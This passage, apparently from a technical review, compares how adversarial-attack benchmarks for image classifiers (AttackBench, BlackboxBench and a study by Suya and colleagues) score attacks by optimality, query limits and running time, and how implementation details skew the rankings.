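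The score uses the whole curve, so it doesn't require choosing a distortion limit, and it ranks fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks together. But A's failure on image 5 doesn't lower its score, because the hardest image sets $\varepsilon_0$, and failing there counts the same as finding the best distance. The hardest image also affects every attack's score. If image 5 needed a distortion of 5 instead of 0.5, and B still found it, both attacks would score 99.3% with no change on the other images. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's distortions are 2% above the best known. Scores also depend on which other attacks are tested. When a new attack finds smaller distances, the other attacks' scores can fall, and AttackBench recalculates them from stored results.

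Some published scores don't fit the definition. The version of APGD in the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, the same as the share of images the network already misclassified. The attack should have scored 0, but the $L_2$ table lists 66.2%. It is safer to compare only attacks that succeeded on nearly every image, as the leading ones did.

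### A tie between DDN and APGD

DDN and APGD tie for first place in $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, with an average optimality of 92.9%. DDN ("decoupled direction and norm") is a minimum-norm attack that shrinks the allowed distortion whenever the current image fools the network and enlarges it otherwise. APGD is the version of PGD with automatic step sizes that AutoAttack also uses. AttackBench's summary lists 998 forward passes, 998 backward passes and 278 seconds for DDN, and 775 forward passes, 755 backward passes and 709 seconds for APGD. APGD therefore seems to need fewer passes but much more time.

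Both differences largely disappear in the results for individual networks. APGD's original code skips images that the network already misclassifies. If it takes about 1,010 forward and 990 backward passes on each correctly classified image, and 20 forward passes on each of the others, the totals match the published counts for all five networks to within one pass. APGD, like DDN, therefore uses the full 2,000 passes on every image that the network initially classifies correctly. Its average is low mainly because one network misclassifies 61% of the images before any attack.

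The summary gives each attack's time on its slowest network, whereas the pass counts are averages. For both attacks, the slowest network was the most accurate of the defended ones. On that network, the APGD code in another library, AdvLib, took 277 seconds, one second less than DDN, and its optimality was 95.7%, compared with 96.0% for the original code. The original APGD code was therefore slow because of its implementation rather than the algorithm.

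The tie in optimality is partly a coincidence of averaging:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy without attack | DDN | APGD, original code | APGD, AdvLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.8% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Certified defence | 39.0% | 88.7% | 81.1% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 89.9% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 65.5% | 83.2% | 92.8% | 95.8% |
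| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 92.4% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Average | | 92.9% | 92.9% | 90.8% |

DDN is ahead of the original APGD on four of the five networks, though by only a tenth of a point on the undefended one. APGD makes up the difference with its lead on the fifth, k-winners-take-all. Without that network, DDN would be first by more than two points. Replacing the certified defence with another ordinary network would probably put APGD first.

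Some older attacks still perform nearly as well as the best newer ones. In $L_\infty$, the iterated FGSM that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016 came third with 94.6%, behind the targeted and ordinary versions of APGD at 97.6% and 97.5%. In $L_2$, the best version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 96.0% on the undefended network, two points below DDN, despite having only 1/200 of its full-strength budget. Newer minimum-norm attacks beat it at 2,000 passes, but the improvement is small on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Single-step FGSM and DeepFool are far behind in $L_2$, averaging about 38% and 41%.

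### Different code for the same attack

The gaps between versions of one attack are often larger. The next table gives the lowest and highest $L_2$ optimality among implementations that succeeded on at least 99% of the images. The defended network is the last one in the table above.

| Attack | Undefended: lowest | Undefended: highest | Defended: lowest | Defended: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
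| PGD | 78.5% | 96.1% | 29.4% | 94.9% |
| FMN, a minimum-norm attack | 66.2% | 97.6% | 48.0% | 96.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65.3% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| APGD | 95.8% | 97.9% | 54.3% | 96.0% |

On the undefended network, the best versions of these four attacks are within two points of one another, while the best and worst versions of Carlini-Wagner are 31 points apart. A researcher who used a weak library version as a baseline could beat it without improving on the algorithm. The researcher would not see this from the success rate, since all of these versions fool the network on nearly every image if the distortion is unlimited.

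Some of the differences come from default settings. In $L_1$, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the APGD in the ART library averages about 26%. Cinà and colleagues contrast this with 90.9% for the original code, but that figure is for a variant designed for $L_1$. AdvLib's ordinary APGD is the closer comparison, and it averages about 81%, 55 points higher than ART's. Cinà and colleagues attribute ART's low score to restarts, because its version starts from five random points by default and the others start from one. If all five starts run in full, each step of the search for the smallest distortion takes about 1,000 passes instead of 200, so only two of the ten steps fit within the limit on passes. For the image with a minimum of 0.3, the search would stop after trying 1 and 0.5. Restarts would make the attack stronger in an ordinary test at one fixed distortion limit.

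Implementations of the same attack also differ in efficiency and default settings. Some versions of Carlini-Wagner and FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD averaged 95.9% in $L_2$, while the original averaged 36.2%. AdvLib defaults to the DLR loss and the original code used cross-entropy, which may explain much of that gap. Cinà and colleagues also found errors, including a version of DeepFool that crashes on certain labels.

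Default settings are a defensible choice for a benchmark, because many researchers run library attacks without changing them. But the score then measures one implementation at its default settings under a particular limit, so a poor score is weak evidence against the algorithm. *STROKE* (2026), which introduces a black-box attack on ImageNet models, sensibly uses separate tables for rival results copied from an earlier paper and for its own reruns, which all use the same images, hardware, batching and method of counting queries.

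### An equal query limit

BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, covers 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks. Each query attack may send up to 10,000 queries per image in untargeted tests and up to 100,000 in targeted ones. Zheng and colleagues chose the higher limit because, with 10,000 queries, most targeted attacks would not succeed on even one image. The distortion limit in the main tests is 0.03 in $L_\infty$ or 3 in $L_2$.

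For CIFAR-10, the query attacks run on all 10,000 test images against four ordinary and two adversarially trained networks. An online leaderboard lists those results, while the paper's charts and analysis cover ImageNet, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the target. The ImageNet rankings may not carry over exactly to CIFAR-10. When Zheng and colleagues shrank ImageNet images, in some tests to 32 by 32 pixels, attacks succeeded less often at the same distortion limit. However, a network trained on small images could behave differently from one that receives shrunken ones.

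The benchmark reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries, both over successful attacks only. Failures therefore lower the success rate but don't enter the query counts, which creates the bias described earlier for such means. A common limit at least makes the bias easy to correct. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of the images with a mean of $m$ queries, and every failure uses the whole limit $Q$, then the number of queries per success is

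$$m + \frac{1-p}{p}\,Q.$$

With $m = 500$, $p = 0.5$ and $Q = 10{,}000$, that is 10,500 queries. Zheng and colleagues instead measure how hard different networks are to attack by dividing the mean $m$ by the success rate $p$, which gives 1,000 here. That ratio rises as attacks fail more often, but it leaves out the queries spent on the failures.

Attacks that use surrogate models perform best in both the label-only and score-based families. Among label-only attacks, CISA has the highest success rate and the lowest mean query count in all four combinations of goal and norm. It starts from an adversarial example made on a surrogate and uses the surrogate's gradients to reduce the distortion. Among score-based attacks, MCG ranks first and P-RGF a close second, and both use surrogates. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, is the best of the random searches. At the tightest distortion limit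 tested, 1/255, it matches MCG's success rate of 31%.

None of the three measures includes local computation. This matters for MCG, which fine-tunes both an image generator and its surrogate as part of the attack. In Wang and colleagues' test, it took longer per image than GreedyPixel despite using fewer queries. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) lists the heavy computation needed to train surrogates as a drawback of attacks that rely on them. Zheng and colleagues mention that transfer attacks which fine-tune their surrogates need more computation, but the ranking doesn't account for it. Their best pairing of two transfer attacks, with an average success rate of 78.5%, combines five surrogates, so every gradient step needs passes through five networks.

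BlackboxBench places BASES, which reweights its surrogates, among the leading score-based attacks, but *TransferBench* found little or no benefit from such reweighting in any of its 17 settings. The results differ mostly because BlackboxBench compares BASES mainly with attacks that use no surrogates, while *TransferBench* compares reweighting attacks with simpler attacks that also use surrogates.

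The query limit may also affect results on defended models. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower on defended ImageNet models than on an ordinary one, whereas BASES and TREMBA lost nearly all their success in the study by Djilani and colleagues. The larger query allowance is only one possible explanation, because the attacks differ and Djilani and colleagues also set a tighter distortion limit.

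A query limit works best when the target belongs to someone else and all the attackers have similar local resources. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) compares black-box attacks on ImageNet using the same query limit and search space for each. It reports success rate, mean query count and average distance to the adversarial examples. The distance helps show whether an attack saved queries by accepting a larger change.

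### Equal running time

A query limit doesn't distinguish between pure transfer attacks, because they all send just one image to the target. Researchers have usually given them the same number of iterations instead, often 10 for untargeted attacks. In BlackboxBench, most untargeted transfer attacks reach about their best performance by 50 iterations, but several that use momentum, which carries over part of the previous gradients, do best at exactly 10 and then get worse. Comparing attacks at 10 iterations rather than 50 therefore favors these momentum attacks.

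Suya and colleagues object to equal iterations because they can take unequal time. They tested 11 transfer attacks, all based on iterated FGSM, with targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201. Two of them changed places:

- **SMI-FGSM** stabilises the gradient by using spatial correlations. It was slightly ahead at equal iterations, even when both attacks ran for 100.
- **MIDI-FGSM** combines momentum with random resizing and padding of the image. It runs nearly twice as fast, and it was ahead when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch.

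Longer runs also changed the success rates. MIDI-FGSM's rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than another attack, Admix-FGSM, took to run 40 iterations. A success rate published at 40 iterations could therefore greatly understate how effective an attack is.

But more time doesn't always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success rate of one untargeted attack peaked at about ten iterations. An attacker with no queries couldn't have found that peak from the surrogates, because the loss on them kept changing until the end of the run and the success rate on them reached 100% almost immediately. An evaluator who reads the peak off a graph is therefore using information that the attacker wouldn't have. It would be fairer to fix the stopping time beforehand, or to let the attacker test a few candidates and count the queries.

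In an appendix, Suya and colleagues extend the argument to query attacks, whose success rates can also change when they are compared by local running time instead of query count. For these attacks, they recommend reporting both, since the attacker still has to pay for queries.

Suya and colleagues acknowledge that running time depends on hardware, and say they chose it because standardising the speed of each component across machines is difficult. Running time also depends on the code: in AttackBench's timings, the original APGD implementation took 709 seconds and AdvLib's took 277. That difference is larger than the factor of nearly two that put MIDI-FGSM ahead of SMI-FGSM, so a better or worse implementation could also have reversed that result.

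Times were inconsistent even for the same code. On the undefended network, the original APGD took 397 seconds in $L_2$ and 712 in $L_\infty$, with identical pass counts. On the most accurate defended network, it took 709 seconds in $L_2$ and 447 in $L_\infty$. The norm can't easily explain these differences because they go in opposite directions. Cinà and colleagues ran the tests on a shared cluster, so the conditions probably varied between jobs.

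Batch size can also change which attack is faster. In the benchmark's $L_\infty$ tests with 128 images per batch, the FoolBox library's iterated FGSM took 692 seconds, while PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack in AdvLib, took 285. With one image at a time, iterated FGSM was faster, taking 10.2 seconds to PDPGD's 12.4. Only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own distortion limit, which probably explains why fixed-budget attacks in other libraries lose so much speed in large batches.

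For transfer attacks, counting passes through the surrogate would avoid some of these problems. If SMI-FGSM is slower because it computes more gradients per iteration, a limit on surrogate passes would correct for that on any hardware. The limit wouldn't account for other work, such as transforming images, and passes through surrogates of different sizes would still take different amounts of time.

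### One scale for all three kinds of attack

The studies leave out different costs:

| Study | What it holds equal | Attacks it ranks this way | Costs outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackBench | Passes through the target | White-box | Other computation |
| BlackboxBench | Maximum number of queries | Score-based and label-only | Surrogates and all local computation |
| Suya and colleagues | Local running time | Transfer | Obtaining the surrogates |

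AttackBench could add query attacks most easily. Its wrapper counts forward passes whether or not the attack also uses gradients, and Cinà and colleagues name black-box attacks as a possible extension. The limit would have to be higher for label-only attacks, which need many thousands of queries. The benchmark would record only one pass per image for a transfer attack unless it also wrapped the surrogate models. Passes through a small surrogate and a large target would then need different weights, and the passes used to train the surrogate would have to be divided among the attacked images.

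The ranking would also have to use the query counts and run times it records. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor describe the best attack as one that also needs fewer queries and less time, but the final ranking depends only on optimality. An attack that uses 200 of its 2,000 passes therefore ranks no higher than an equally optimal one that uses them all. Plotting optimality against the number of passes would show the difference.

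White-box attacks are hard to fit into BlackboxBench because they have no natural query count. Researchers who run the target themselves can reasonably count a gradient as two queries, but no number of queries to a service that returns only labels will yield an exact gradient. The benchmark could still report white-box results as a reference for what is possible at the same distortion. To rank attacks that use surrogates alongside those that don't, it would need to record local passes and set-up as well as queries.

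Running time can in principle include everything an attack does, including gradient steps, surrogate training and waiting for answers. Comparing times requires fixed hardware and an assumption about how fast the target responds, which can change which attack is faster. On AttackBench's undefended network, DDN's 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes took 262 seconds, apparently for a batch of 128 images, or about 2 seconds per image. Comparing this with FAB, which uses mostly backward passes, suggests that a forward pass took about 0.12 seconds per batch, or one millisecond per image. If Square Attack needed its mean of 147 queries on this network, it would take about 0.14 seconds per image on the same hardware, and about 15 seconds on a remote service that answers one query every tenth of a second. It would therefore be about 14 times faster than DDN in the first case and 7 times slower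 in the second. These times don't rank the two attacks, because DDN looks for the smallest change and Square Attack for any success within a limit.
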